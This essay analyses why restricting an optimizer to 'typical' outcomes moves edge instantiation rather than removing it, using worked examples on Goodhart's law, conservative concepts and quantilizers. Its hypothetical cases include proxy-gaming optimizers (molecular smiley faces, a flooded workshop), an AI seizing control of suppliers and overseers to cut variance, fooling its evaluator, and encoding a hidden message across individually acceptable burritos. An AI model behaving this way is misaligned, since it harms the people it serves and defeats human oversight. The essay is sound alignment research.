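# Why restricting an optimizer to typical outcomes relocates edge instantiation instead of removing it

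## Extreme solutions and the proposal to permit only typical ones

Edge instantiation is a failure that some AI safety researchers expect from powerful optimizers. It occurs when the option that scores highest on an imperfectly stated goal is a strange extreme of what people had in mind, or not an instance of it at all. One proposed remedy is to let the optimizer choose only options that resemble ones people have already approved.

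An optimizer is any process that searches through options, such as designs, plans or whole future states of the world, and picks the one with the highest score. Its feasible set contains everything it could bring about, so a planner with an airline has a larger feasible set than a planner with a bicycle. The score, called the proxy or U, comes from a function that somebody wrote down or trained, and it nearly always leaves out part of what people really want, called the true value or V. The optimizer is given U because nobody can write V down in full. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) builds a formal theory on this distinction, in which a reward model fitted to human choices and a hand-written count of passed software tests are both proxies.

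A gap between U and V usually does little damage while the optimizer is weak. A weak optimizer finds ordinary options, and U and V mostly agree on those because the designers had them in mind when they chose U. A stronger optimizer finds options that nobody thought about.

### Smiles and cauldrons

The best-known example comes from a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. He suggested building machines that learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then making what they learned the basic motive of more intelligent machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety theorist, asked whether such a machine would tile the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. If the score rises with the number of smiles and matter is limited, the highest-scoring option is to make each smile as small as the recognizer will still count, since smaller smiles leave matter for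 more of them. These smiles look nothing like a person smiling.

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard accused Yudkowsky of confusing reinforcement learning, a general framework for learning from reward, with one particular algorithm, the feed-forward neural network. In another answer, which Yudkowsky (2008) quotes in part in *Magical Categories*, Hibbard argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer that was more accurate than people and that tiny pictures would not fool.

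Yudkowsky replied that training examples cannot guarantee that the machine will learn to exclude molecular smiley faces. Suppose the examples are three smiles labeled "positive" and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car labeled "negative". A rule that counts molecular smiley faces as smiles fits all of these labels, and so does a rule that excludes them. The examples don't determine which rule the machine learns; that depends on how it generalizes. Yudkowsky also granted, for the sake of argument, that the machine could recognize human smiles exactly as Hibbard would. A superintelligence with the goal of producing those smiles could still wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies. Earlier in its development, when it could produce smiles only by pleasing its programmers, the same machine would have seemed to work well.

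Another thought experiment is based on the story of the Sorcerer's Apprentice. Somebody tells an artificial agent to fill a cauldron, expecting it to add about four buckets of water and stop, but the agent floods the workshop. In the simplest version, the proxy increases with the amount of water in contact with the inside of the cauldron, so 4,000 buckets score higher than four.

Each time the designer rules out an extreme plan they foresaw, the maximum over the remaining plans lies at another extreme. Suppose the designer forbids the agent to move more than 50 kilograms of material in total. The agent stays under the limit by building small helper machines, which build more machines, which flood the workshop. The designer then caps the score, giving 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets and 0 otherwise. But the agent maximizes its expected score, which is now the probability of success,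 so it still builds a crowd of helpers to refill the cauldron in case something goes wrong, raising that probability from 99.9% to 99.99%. Finally, the designer tells the agent to accept any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999. Flooding the workshop also meets this threshold, and the agent could select it if just one step in its search ranks plans by some other measure, such as how little disk space they need.

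These stories about agents with enormous feasible sets show that the failure is possible, not that it is common. Marklund and colleagues point out that most recorded cases of reward hacking, in which a system exploits a loophole in its objective, have been benign, and that designers could typically fix them by changing the objective. But they also give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a fixed score over outcomes provably produces catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour stays safe. In their example, a humanoid robot running on an untrained network falls over and lies there, and it would need competence to do anything worse.

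### What the goal leaves out

In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the usual explanation for why the highest-scoring option should be extreme and not merely unexpected. If an objective depends on only k of the n variables that a system can affect, optimizing it will often drive the other variables to extreme values, and people may care about one of those variables.

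Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people care about multiple attributes of the world and more of each is better, but limited resources force trade-offs among them. The proxy includes only some of these attributes. Their first theorem is that if an optimizer settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value in that state. If one of the missing attributes were still above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy does include. That would increase the proxy score, so the optimizer would not yet have reached its final state.

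The paper's example is a system that recommends posts to users. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and V is the sum of the four. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and quality, since those are easier to measure. If no attribute can fall below zero, V is highest when all four are 5, for a total of 20. The proxy is highest when revenue and quality are about 7.07 each and diversity and well-being are zero, which gives a V of about 14.1.

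That is a loss but hardly a disaster, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the end state in their first theorem need not be a bad one. Their second theorem does give a disastrous result, but it requires stronger conditions. The feasible states that reach any given level of true value must form a closed and bounded set, which roughly means that no attribute can grow without limit while true value stays at or above that level. The attributes missing from the proxy must also be able to fall very far. Under those conditions, optimizing the proxy eventually pushes true value below any given level.

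Russell's word was "often", and the exceptions matter for the remedy. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* takes the case of an AI that makes widgets. Conventional methods yield 10, efficient methods 15, and taking over the world yields 10^60. An AI with the goal of making as many as possible has a reason to take over the world. An AI with the goal of making 15 seems to have no such reason, because efficient production already gets there and everything else can stay as it is. The trouble returns once production fluctuates. Let w be the number of widgets and let the score be −(w − 15)². The expected score then works out as

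E[−(w − 15)²] = −Var(w) − (E[w] − 15)²

Ordinary good work brings the average to 15 and makes the squared term on the right vanish. The variance remains, and the AI can keep improving its score by reducing it toward zero with spare capacity, control over suppliers and eventually control over anyone who might interfere. Hitting an ordinary target that precisely is also extreme. For ordinariness to help, it must apply to the rest of the outcome and how the AI achieves it, as well as to the numbers in the goal.

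### Conservative concepts

Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, proposes permitting only typical solutions. It starts with a guessing game in which someone thinks of a set of numbers and, when asked, says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 are in the set and that 4, 14 and 28 are not. Several rules fit these answers.

| Rule | Accepts, beyond the four examples | Largest number accepted |
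| --- | --- | --- |
| All odd numbers | every other odd number, including −1 and 9^999 | no limit |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 7, 9, 11, 15, 17 | 19 |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7, 11, 17 | 19 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | nothing | 19 |

An ordinary learning algorithm favours the simplest rule, "all odd numbers". An optimizer looking for the largest number that rule accepts can choose 9^999 or something larger. Under any of the narrower rules, the largest number it can choose is 19, which a person has approved. A conservative concept is a rule that stays simple while accepting as little as possible.

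Both halves of that definition are needed, as an example in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) shows. An AI system learns to make screwdrivers from 10,000 examples of screwdrivers and 10,000 of other things. The simplest concept would include extremely tiny screwdrivers, which may be cheaper to make. The narrowest would contain only the 10,000 originals, and since the system cannot copy any of those exactly, it could make nothing. People want something in between, which yields "a pretty average screwdriver". A plain classifier does not supply that. If the system builds whatever object the classifier labels "screwdriver" with the most confidence, its search will favor odd objects of a kind missing from the negative examples. Taylor and colleagues said they did not know whether "conservative concept" names one natural thing.

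The burrito problem concerns food safety instead of tools. Designers show a powerful AI five burritos and five other objects, and want it to make a real burrito that is safe to eat. None of the ten contains botulinum toxin, so nothing in the examples makes the simplest rule exclude it. The designers could add a burrito poisoned with botulinum as a negative example, but the system might still accept ricin, and after a ricin example it might still accept radioactive iodine-131. Listing poisons fails for the same reason that patching the cauldron did. The conservative approach relies on the positive examples instead. All five burritos are free of every poison, including those nobody thought of, so a rule that accepts only things very similar to them has some chance of excluding those poisons too.

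Arbital adds that the boundary has to go around the burritos themselves, as the system models them, and not around their images, because a poisoned burrito and a wholesome one can look identical on camera.

Christiano (2016), an alignment researcher, argued that conservatism does not have to be added by hand if there is a good evaluator. He thought it was hopeless to rely on a system extending the idea of "burrito" to new cases as people intended, and instead defined a burrito as whatever some evaluation process would accept if it had enough time. A learner that can grasp "definitely a burrito" will then make definite burritos, because those earn its reward. Yudkowsky asked whether this assumed a rating machine that the system could not seize, or fool with a poison unknown to the machine's builders. Christiano replied that the judge could be stronger than the producer. If it inspects only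 one burrito in a hundred, it can spend 50 times as much effort on each inspection as the producer spends on a burrito, and still use only half as much effort in total. He thought this would probably be enough but was not sure, and called finding a strategy by which the judge wins the biggest open problem for his approach.

### Conservative planning

Conservative planning limits how the system makes something, just as a conservative concept limits what it makes. To make a burrito, a conservative planner buys ingredients at a shop and cooks them, because burritos are usually made that way, rather than starting by building nanomachinery. Arbital also describes a video game in which the AI watches human players and then has to control a figure that moves a box to the far end of a room. The figure can fly, but the players in the examples all stayed on the ground, so a conservative plan keeps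 it on the ground too.

When only an unusual plan will work, the system could flag the unusual step and ask a person before taking it. The restriction can also back up other safeguards. Suppose a measure meant to keep the AI's side effects small has a loophole that favours turning all matter within reach into pink cars. The restriction would rule out that plan because it would include steps, such as taking stars apart for material, that no approved plan ever contained.

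With both restrictions in place, the concept in the smile example covers only smiles on living human heads that are feeling pleasure, and the planner uses only familiar ways of producing them. Arbital's example of a familiar way is giving people heroin. The entry claims only that this result is closer to the intended goal than a galaxy of molecular smileys, not that it solves the problem of aligning AI with human values. That claim is true, and such an improvement is about as much as typicality can promise by itself.

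### The permitted region

A working system needs a definition of "typical", which requires three things. The first is a base distribution, the probability distribution of ordinary behaviour or outcomes against which the system measures typicality. For burritos, it might be the burritos that people cook, each weighted by how common it is. Designers have only samples from this distribution, such as the five burritos on the table.

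The designers use those samples to train a typicality detector, a model that scores how closely a new option resembles the examples. Researchers have sketched various ways to do this. *Open-Category Classification* suggests penalizing a classifier both for complexity and for the volume of input space it assigns to known categories, so that it answers "I don't know" for most of the space. *Conservative classifiers* (Taylor, 2015) proposes a detector that compares the distribution behind the training data with the one it predicts for new data, and rejects any point that is much more probable under the second than under the first.

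Finally the designers choose a threshold. Everything feasible that scores above it makes up the permitted region, and the optimizer picks the option with the highest U inside that region. (A quantilizer makes different use of the base distribution and draws at random from its better-scoring part.)

Russell's observation helps explain the appeal of requiring typicality. A proxy constrains only the variables it includes, but a typicality requirement could in principle keep all variables near their usual values, including unlisted ones, as long as the detector is sensitive to them. The hope on Arbital was that a system staying "in the center of what's already been positively classified" might avoid edge instantiation altogether. Such a system might also handle new capabilities better, since a planner that keeps to familiar methods would continue using them even after much larger options became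 available.

The same entry raises the main worry about its own proposal, which is that if safety depends on the conservatism requirement, the requirement has to withstand whatever optimization the system applies to it. The concept might be simple enough to have no loopholes, but even a simple and conservative concept could include some dangerous instances, and a strong enough search for the best-scoring member of the class might find one. Arbital suggests defining "conservative" to exclude any option that is the only member of the class with the special property the search is looking for. But it notes that any event the AI plans might then count as special simply because the AI planned it.

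## Find where the best permitted option lies

Arbital raises the worry that a strong search might find the dangerous members of even a conservative class. This is a claim about where a maximum lies. The relocation argument has the following steps.

1. A typicality detector with a threshold gives the optimizer a new, smaller feasible set, the permitted region.
2. If the proxy has no peak inside that region, its maximum lies on the region's boundary.
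3. If the region contains false accepts, which are options that the detector passes although people would not call them typical, the maximum may lie in one of them.
4. If the detector ignores a dimension, the maximum may lie far out along it.
5. In all these cases the optimizer again chooses an extreme option, so the restriction has moved edge instantiation to a new place without removing it.

Step 1 is true almost by definition. Shrinking the permitted region can reduce the exploitable margin, which is the largest amount by which U overstates V anywhere in the region, and can never increase it. But the optimizer's choice may still get worse. Suppose a planner has three options: a strange one that scores 10 and is worth 10, an ordinary-looking one that scores 9 and is worth −5, and a dull one that scores 1 and is worth 1. With no detector, the planner picks the strange option. If a detector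 rejects that option, the planner picks the ordinary-looking one, which is worth −5.

### Why the maximum is usually on the boundary

An option is in the interior of the region if small changes in any direction keep it permitted. An interior option can be the maximum only if it is a peak, meaning that no small change raises U. Many proxies have no peak. The amount of water in a cauldron, the number of smiles and advertising revenue can all keep rising as long as more is available.

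In reinforcement learning, the best permitted option normally lies on the boundary of the permitted set. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) represents each policy (a rule for choosing actions) by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible frequencies form a convex polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and expected reward is a linear function on it. Unless all policies earn the same, that function has no peak inside the polytope, so its maximum lies on the boundary. A typicality restriction would reduce the polytope to a smaller piece, and the maximum would then lie on the boundary of that piece.

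While the policy is in the interior of the solid, raising the proxy also raises true reward, as long as the directions of the two rewards are less than 90 degrees apart. When training reaches a face, the policy has to turn and slide along it, and true reward may then start to fall.

Often the true reward doesn't fall, though. Karwowski and colleagues collected 30,400 data points from small simulated environments and found that true reward rose and then dropped in 19.3% of them. In the rest, the hardest optimization gave as much true reward as any weaker setting. The percentage depends on the proxies they tested, which ranged from the true reward itself to an unrelated one. Still, the results show that a maximum on the boundary need not be a bad one, so the argument works only if U and V also diverge there.

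### An example with 100 features

Suppose every outcome has 100 features that ordinarily vary independently, each with a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The proxy U is the first feature. The designers know the exact base distribution, so their detector has no learning errors, and they set it to accept the 99% of outcomes nearest the centre.

The squared distance from the centre is the sum of 100 squared features. It averages 100, so an ordinary outcome lies about 10 from the centre. 99% of outcomes have a squared distance of at most 135.8, so the permitted region is a ball whose radius is the square root of 135.8, about 11.65.

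The optimizer now has to make the first feature as large as possible while keeping the sum of squares at or below 135.8. A nonzero value in any of the other 99 features uses up part of that limit without raising the score, so the optimizer sets them all to 0 and the first feature to 11.65. The probability that an ordinary outcome has a first feature that large is about 10^−31.

The detector has worked as designed. With independent normal features, an outcome's probability density depends only on its distance from the centre, so the chosen outcome is just as dense as any other at distance 11.65, and one ordinary outcome in a hundred lies further out. Its direction is strange because all of its distance is in the one feature that counts toward the score, whereas ordinary outcomes spread theirs over 100 features, roughly 1 for each. Also rejecting outcomes too close to the centre would not change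 which outcome is chosen.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives a common account of why proxies fail, in which strong optimization pushes language models into low-density regions, containing outputs that were scarce in the evaluator's training data, where the proxy breaks down. In this example, the optimizer still ends up somewhere that ordinary data will never reach, even though the designers have a perfect density threshold, which seems like the natural remedy.

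Now let true value V equal the proxy U up to 4 and fall one for one beyond it, so that V = 8 − U when U is above 4. The chosen outcome is worth about −3.65, which is about 7.65 less than the best permitted outcome, worth 4. An outcome drawn at random is worth about 0 on average, so the optimizer has done worse than chance. Without the detector it would have done far worse, because only physics would have limited the first feature.

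The result depends heavily on the number of features. The table keeps the 99% rule and changes nothing else.

| Features | Radius of the permitted region | True value of the chosen outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.58 | 2.58 |
| 10 | 4.82 | 3.18 |
| 40 | 7.98 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 11.65 | −3.65 |
| 1,000 | 33.27 | −25.27 |

The radius grows roughly with the square root of the number of features, while the ordinary range of any single feature stays the same. With more than 40 features, the optimizer's choice is worse than a random draw.

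The shape of the region also matters. Suppose the designers check each feature separately, with limits that let 99% of ordinary outcomes pass all 100 checks. Each feature must then stay within about 3.89 of zero. The highest possible U is 3.89, and since the proxy is accurate there, the outcome is worth 3.89, almost the best available. Now suppose U is instead the sum of all 100 features divided by 10, which also has a standard normal distribution. The optimizer sets every feature to 3.89 and gets a score of 38.9, whereas the ball would have limited the score to 11.65. Designers can work out which shape suits a hand-written proxy, but this is much harder with a learned reward model.

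### False accepts and missing dimensions

The word "may" in step 3 is needed because a false accept affects a maximizer's choice only if it outscores everything else in the region. A detector could wrongly pass a million odd options with low scores and the optimizer would pick none of them, but it would pick a single odd option that had the highest score.

This is why tests on ordinary data provide so little evidence about safety here. If the designers of the 100-feature system drew outcomes at random and compared U with V, they would find a difference about once in 32,000 draws, and the average overstatement would be about 0.000014. The exploitable margin is 15.3, roughly a million times as large.

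There is also reason to expect the highest-scoring options to be bad. *Goodhart's Curse*, a reference entry named after a term Yudkowsky coined, argues that a search for high values of U tends to find options where U exceeds V, even if the system has no ill intent, because an upward error is one way to get a high score. The entry applies the same argument to any flaw in the definition of "conservative".

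A missing dimension can cause trouble in two ways. The simpler one is that the proxy rewards the dimension directly. If the detector in the 100-feature example checked only features 2 to 100, the optimizer could push the first feature as far as it could with no detector at all.

The other way works through limited resources. In the recommender system that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe, optimizing only revenue and quality gave a true value of 14.1 out of a possible 20. Suppose we add a detector that requires diversity of at least 4, because earlier feeds always had that much. The optimizer then sets revenue and quality to about 6.48 each, diversity to 4 and well-being to 0, which raises the true value to 17.0. If the detector also requires well-being of at least 4, the true value rises to 19.7.

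All these maxima lie on a boundary, and the last is nearly as good as the designers could have hoped for. So the argument's conclusion doesn't follow from its steps alone. A restriction can move the maximum to a good outcome if it covers the variables people care about and its limits are close to the values they want.

### A limit on the loss

How much true value can the optimizer's choice cost? Let a be the permitted option with the highest U, which the optimizer chooses, and let b be the permitted option with the highest V, which people would have chosen. The loss splits into three parts:

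V(b) − V(a) = [V(b) − U(b)] + [U(b) − U(a)] + [U(a) − V(a)]

The middle part can't be positive, because a has the highest U in the region. Dropping it gives a limit:

V(b) − V(a) ≤ [V(b) − U(b)] + [U(a) − V(a)]

The loss is at most the proxy's understatement at the best option plus its overstatement at the chosen one. In the 100-feature example, U and V are both 4 at the best outcome, so the understatement is 0. At the chosen outcome, U is 11.65 and V is -3.65, so the overstatement is about 15.3. The actual loss is 7.65, half the limit. The difference comes from the middle part, since the chosen outcome scores 7.65 more than the best one on the proxy.

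Designers don't know beforehand which option the search will choose, so to be safe they have to replace the overstatement at *a* with the exploitable margin, which is the worst overstatement anywhere in the region. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, proved a general theorem of this kind and showed that no tighter limit holds in every case.

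They stress that the margin is harder to keep small than the understatement, because the proxy must not greatly overstate any option, whereas a small understatement only requires it to score one reasonably good option accurately. They also argue that learning systems are likely to come close to the worst case in practice. There are enormous numbers of bad policies and few good ones, and a limited dataset leaves the value of most policies uncertain, so some bad policies will get scores that are much too high.

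The limit compares the choice with the best permitted option, so if every option in the region is terrible, the loss can be zero and the outcome still terrible. The margin also means nothing until somebody fixes the scale of U. Adding 5 to every proxy score doesn't change the optimizer's choice, but it raises the margin by 5 and lowers the understatement by 5, so only their sum stays the same.

### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

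Goodhart's law, which takes its name from the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen. Two of them need only selection by score, and those are the ones that matter most for a typicality detector. (In causal Goodhart, intervening to raise the measure breaks its connection to the goal, and in adversarial Goodhart, another agent exploits the measure for its own ends.)

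Regressional Goodhart occurs when the proxy is true value plus random error. Options with very high scores tend to have a high value and a positive error, so their value is predictably lower than their score. A coach who picks basketball players by height will get players who are better than average, but by less than the coach would expect from their height.

Noise does more damage when some options are noisier than others. *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example with ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the agent's estimates of them have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and the estimates have a standard deviation of $100. All ten estimates are right on average, yet an agent that takes the action with the highest estimate will choose a bad one about nine times in ten. A typicality detector helps only if the badly estimated actions also look unusual.

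The usual remedy is to correct each estimate for its likely error. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives an example in which true values have a standard deviation of 1 and each measurement is off by exactly 10, upward or downward with equal odds. An option that measures 11 almost certainly has a true value of 1, and one that measures −8 almost certainly has a true value of 2, so an agent that corrects for the error will prefer the second. The correction depends on the agent's assumptions about the noise being accurate, and it is often infeasible to compute exactly.

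In extremal Goodhart, selection moves into a region where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. One cause is a model that is too simple, such as a straight line fitted to a slight curve, which is accurate over the observed range but badly wrong outside it. Another is a change of regime. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges, which may read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for.

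Typicality restrictions are meant to prevent extremal Goodhart. Demski and Garrabrant describe the hope that typical outputs avoid it and that only optimizing too hard takes a system out of the typical range. The 100-feature example shows how this hope can fail, because the regime changes at 4 but a region containing 99% of ordinary outcomes extends to 11.65.

The relationship between the proxy and the true value could also change for the better. *The reverse Goodhart problem* points out that for any true value that falls below its proxy at the extremes, there is a mirror image that exceeds the proxy by the same amount. In the 100-feature example, the mirror image of V is 3U − 8 when U is above 4, which makes the chosen outcome worth about 27 instead of −3.65. Data with U below 4 fit both versions equally well. Some realistic cases also work this way. Someone who cares about everybody's total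 welfare, and uses the welfare of the worst-off as a proxy, may get more value than the proxy indicates.

So the mathematics of maxima alone doesn't show whether extreme options are bad. Concluding that they are requires a further reason, such as the competition for resources in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model or the scarcity of good policies that Buckman and colleagues describe. Both reasons seem strong for powerful systems acting in a world that people have arranged to suit themselves, but they have to be checked case by case for narrow tasks.

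### The tail of the error

Recent theory describes more exactly when selecting by a proxy helps and when it hurts. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the proxy as true value plus an error, keep only the options with the highest proxy scores, and ask what happens to true value as they keep a smaller fraction. They found that the answer depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly the probability of very large errors falls off. It falls off extremely fast in a normal distribution but slowly in a power law, where huge errors are rare but never negligible. All but the last row of this table assume that the error is independent of true value.

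| True value | Error | Effect of selecting harder on the proxy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | Normal | True value keeps rising, though its correlation with the proxy slowly fades |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | True value rises, then levels off |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | True value rises, then falls back to where it started |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The proxy becomes an excellent guide |
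| Power law | Power law with a much thicker tail | The proxy and true value become negatively correlated |
| Exponential, with no lower limit | Power law, thickest where true value is worst | True value falls without limit |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when selecting harder is useless and strong when it does harm. They think a designer has little to fear if the distributions are normal. If the error's standard deviation is a tenth of true value's, the correlation holds up until the optimizer keeps only about 2 options in 10^22. But with thick tails, their rough rule is that a proxy whose correlation with true value is 0.99 may become counterproductive for selecting anything narrower than the top 14%, and that selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

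They also simulated a recommender system whose proxy underestimated how much past recommendations change what a user asks for. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the proxy and true value had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest proxy score had a true value of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best setting.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) mainly studies a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another, but it reaches similar conclusions for an agent that accepts any option above a score threshold. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings average true value back to what it was with no selection. If the error's tail is very light and true value has no upper limit, average true value grows without limit. Kwa and colleagues also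 found that the scores of two open-source reward models seemed mostly light-tailed. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed too but doesn't prove it, and Kwa and colleagues doubted that real errors are independent of true value.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the independence assumption. If true value and error are jointly normal, and true value varies more than error, selecting harder still raises true value without limit, whatever the correlation between them. They call this case benign. But a light-tailed error does not guarantee safety. In another case, which they built so that large errors tend to occur where true value is low, selecting harder pushes true value toward its minimum of zero, and it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail.

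In the 100-feature example, a simpler case of the same problem, the error is zero up to 4 and then grows at twice the rate of a normal variable, so its tail is light. Selection still ruins the outcome because large errors occur only where true value is falling.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that designers can't find out which case they are in. Nobody can write down V, so nobody can calculate the tail of U − V or locate in advance the point at which optimization turns harmful. They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimization, set with a margin of safety.

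That claim is too strong if a designer can put some limit on how wrong the proxy is. Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for when to stop training that provably avoids the drop in true reward, given an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The rule prevented the drop in all their experiments, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the assumed limit is smaller than the true angle, the guarantee no longer holds.

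The tail results describe what happens as selection becomes ever stricter and the available scores have no upper limit. If the permitted region is bounded and the error has no sudden jumps to infinity, the error has a largest value there, and the designer can ask about the exploitable margin instead of the tail. This helps because a margin can be small enough to tolerate. Its size depends on how far the region extends beyond the point where the proxy goes wrong.

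### When the argument fails

If the proxy is within e of the true value everywhere in the permitted region, the loss is at most 2e, wherever the maximum lies. In the one-feature example, e is zero because the region ends at 2.58 and the proxy is exact up to 4, so the optimizer picks the best permitted option. The bound requires accuracy on every permitted option, so a low average error on ordinary data isn't enough evidence that it holds.

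The argument also fails if the proxy has a peak inside the permitted region that is a good outcome and scores higher than anything on the boundary. This may be the most promising case for typicality. *Goodhart's Curse* suggests that a proxy often has many peaks, including one at what people want and a higher one at a terrible outcome. A proxy for burritos might have a modest peak at a good burrito and a much higher one at something awful that nobody has ever cooked. A region that includes the lower peak and excludes the higher one gives the optimizer the right target. But the lower peak must be a peak along every variable the system can affect. The score for making exactly 15 widgets seemed to have such a peak, until the AI found that it could keep raising its score by making production more reliable.

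Finally, the optimizer may be too weak to reach the bad options. Suppose the optimizer in the 100-feature example can only draw permitted outcomes at random and keep the one with the highest score. The best of a thousand draws has a first feature of about 3.2, and the best of a million about 4.8. Both are worth about 3.2, not far below the maximum of 4. The optimizer would need more than 10^15 draws to find an outcome with a first feature of 8, which is worth nothing. But this protection depends on the optimizer's search method as well as its computing power. An optimizer that follows the slope of U raises the first feature step by step, lowers the others to keep the outcome permitted, and reaches 11.65 in a fraction of a second on an ordinary computer.

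## Decide whether to judge steps, whole plans or outcomes

A detector for a burrito-making system could examine each action, such as buying beans or heating a pan. It could also examine the full sequence of actions, or the state of the world afterwards, including the burrito. Each choice gives a different permitted region, and an optimizer can pass one check while failing another badly.

### Typical steps and an atypical outcome

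A random walk along a line starts at 0 and takes 100 steps. Each step is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so steps to the left and right mostly cancel. The variances of independent steps add, so the end point has a variance of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. About two thirds of ordinary walks end within 10 of the start.

Now an optimizer chooses the steps, with the end point as its proxy. It moves exactly 1 to the right every time and ends at 100. No single step is unusual, since about 16% of ordinary steps go at least that far to the right. But the end point is 10 standard deviations out, and an ordinary walk gets that far right about once in 10^23 tries.

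Judging the whole plan doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the designers treat the 100 steps as 100 features and reuse the ball-shaped region from the earlier example, so they accept any plan whose squared steps add up to at most 135.8. The squared steps in the optimizer's plan add up to 100, the average for ordinary walks, so the plan passes. It is unusual because all its steps point the same way, but squaring them removes their direction.

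The table compares three checks, each set to pass 99% of ordinary walks.

| What the detector checks | Limit | Furthest end point an optimizer can reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each step separately | 3.89 in either direction | 389 |
| The whole plan, by its sum of squares | 135.8 | 116.5 |
| The end point | 25.8 in either direction | 25.8 |

The end-point check is by far the tightest, because it measures what the proxy rewards. But it ignores the route, so it would also pass a walk that went 1,000 to the right and came back. If the position represented a reactor's temperature, the middle of the walk would matter more than its end. A whole-plan check that followed the running total would catch both the steady march and the round trip, but the designers would have to know that the running total matters.

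### How small departures multiply

A detector that sees one ordinary step can't tell that the optimizer takes the same step every time. Designers can limit frequencies instead. Suppose the system chooses its steps at random, and at every point it may make any given next step at most k times as likely as in ordinary behaviour. The probability of a plan is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each taken given the steps before it. A plan of T steps can therefore become up to

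k × k × … × k = k^T

times likelier than usual.

In a simpler walk, each step is one unit left or right with equal probability. Setting k to 2 lets the system go right every time, which makes the 100-step all-right walk 2^100, or about 10^30, times as likely as usual. With k at 1.1, the multiplier for 100 steps is about 13,800, and with k at 1.01 it is 2.7. To keep the multiplier for the whole plan to at most 10, designers have to set k no higher than about 1.023, which leaves the system very little freedom at any step. If ordinary behaviour produces some disastrous plan once in 10^12 tries, a k of 2 may let the system produce it every time if the plan has 40 or more steps.

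Quantilizers have this problem when they choose step by step. A quantilizer that draws from the best tenth of its base distribution makes each option at most 10 times likelier. Its expected cost is therefore at most 10 times that of the base distribution, according to *New paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). This guarantee covers a single choice, and the announcement adds that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Over ten such choices in a row, the bound grows to 10^10. Limits on each token (a word or part of a word) in a language model's output have the same weakness, which *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces to errors that accumulate over the sequence.

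One way to avoid this problem is to select whole plans. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, ranked complete recorded episodes of three games and trained systems to imitate the best-scoring fraction. If a system reproduces the best tenth of episodes faithfully, the multiplier is 10 for the entire episode, however many moves it contains. This method requires many complete examples. Carey had 380 recorded games of video pinball, so the best 1% is only about four games.

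The multiplier k^T is also a worst case, reached only when the harm depends on all the steps together. If each burrito has its own small chance of being undercooked, whatever happened to the others, the expected number of undercooked burritos rises by a factor of at most k, even over thousands. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* similarly assumes that the unknown harm is a penalty that builds up step by step. For problems with a finite list of states and actions, it gives an algorithm that finds the best policy in a reasonable time. So a step-by-step limit can be adequate for a harm that adds up, but it is weak against one that requires coordination across steps.

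Taylor ran into the coordination problem in 2015 in *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, which considers a system that prints burritos from files specifying the position of every atom. The system's distribution of burritos has n "bits of unnaturalness" if the burrito whose probability it raises most is 2^n times as likely as under natural production. The expected harm from a printed burrito is then at most 2^n times that from a natural one, so a single burrito that is only slightly unnatural may well be harmless. But a long series drawn from the same distribution can be very unnatural. With enough burritos, someone could work out most of the distribution, which could contain a dangerous message.

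For example, suppose half of all natural burritos contain more beans than rice. By choosing which kind to print, the system uses one bit of unnaturalness per burrito, so 1,000 burritos can encode a 1,000-bit message even though each one would pass inspection. Taylor suggested also limiting how unnatural the process that produces the distribution can be. That seems right, because real kitchens have their own recipes too, so a long run of similar burritos need not be suspicious.

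### Plans that cheat in acceptable steps

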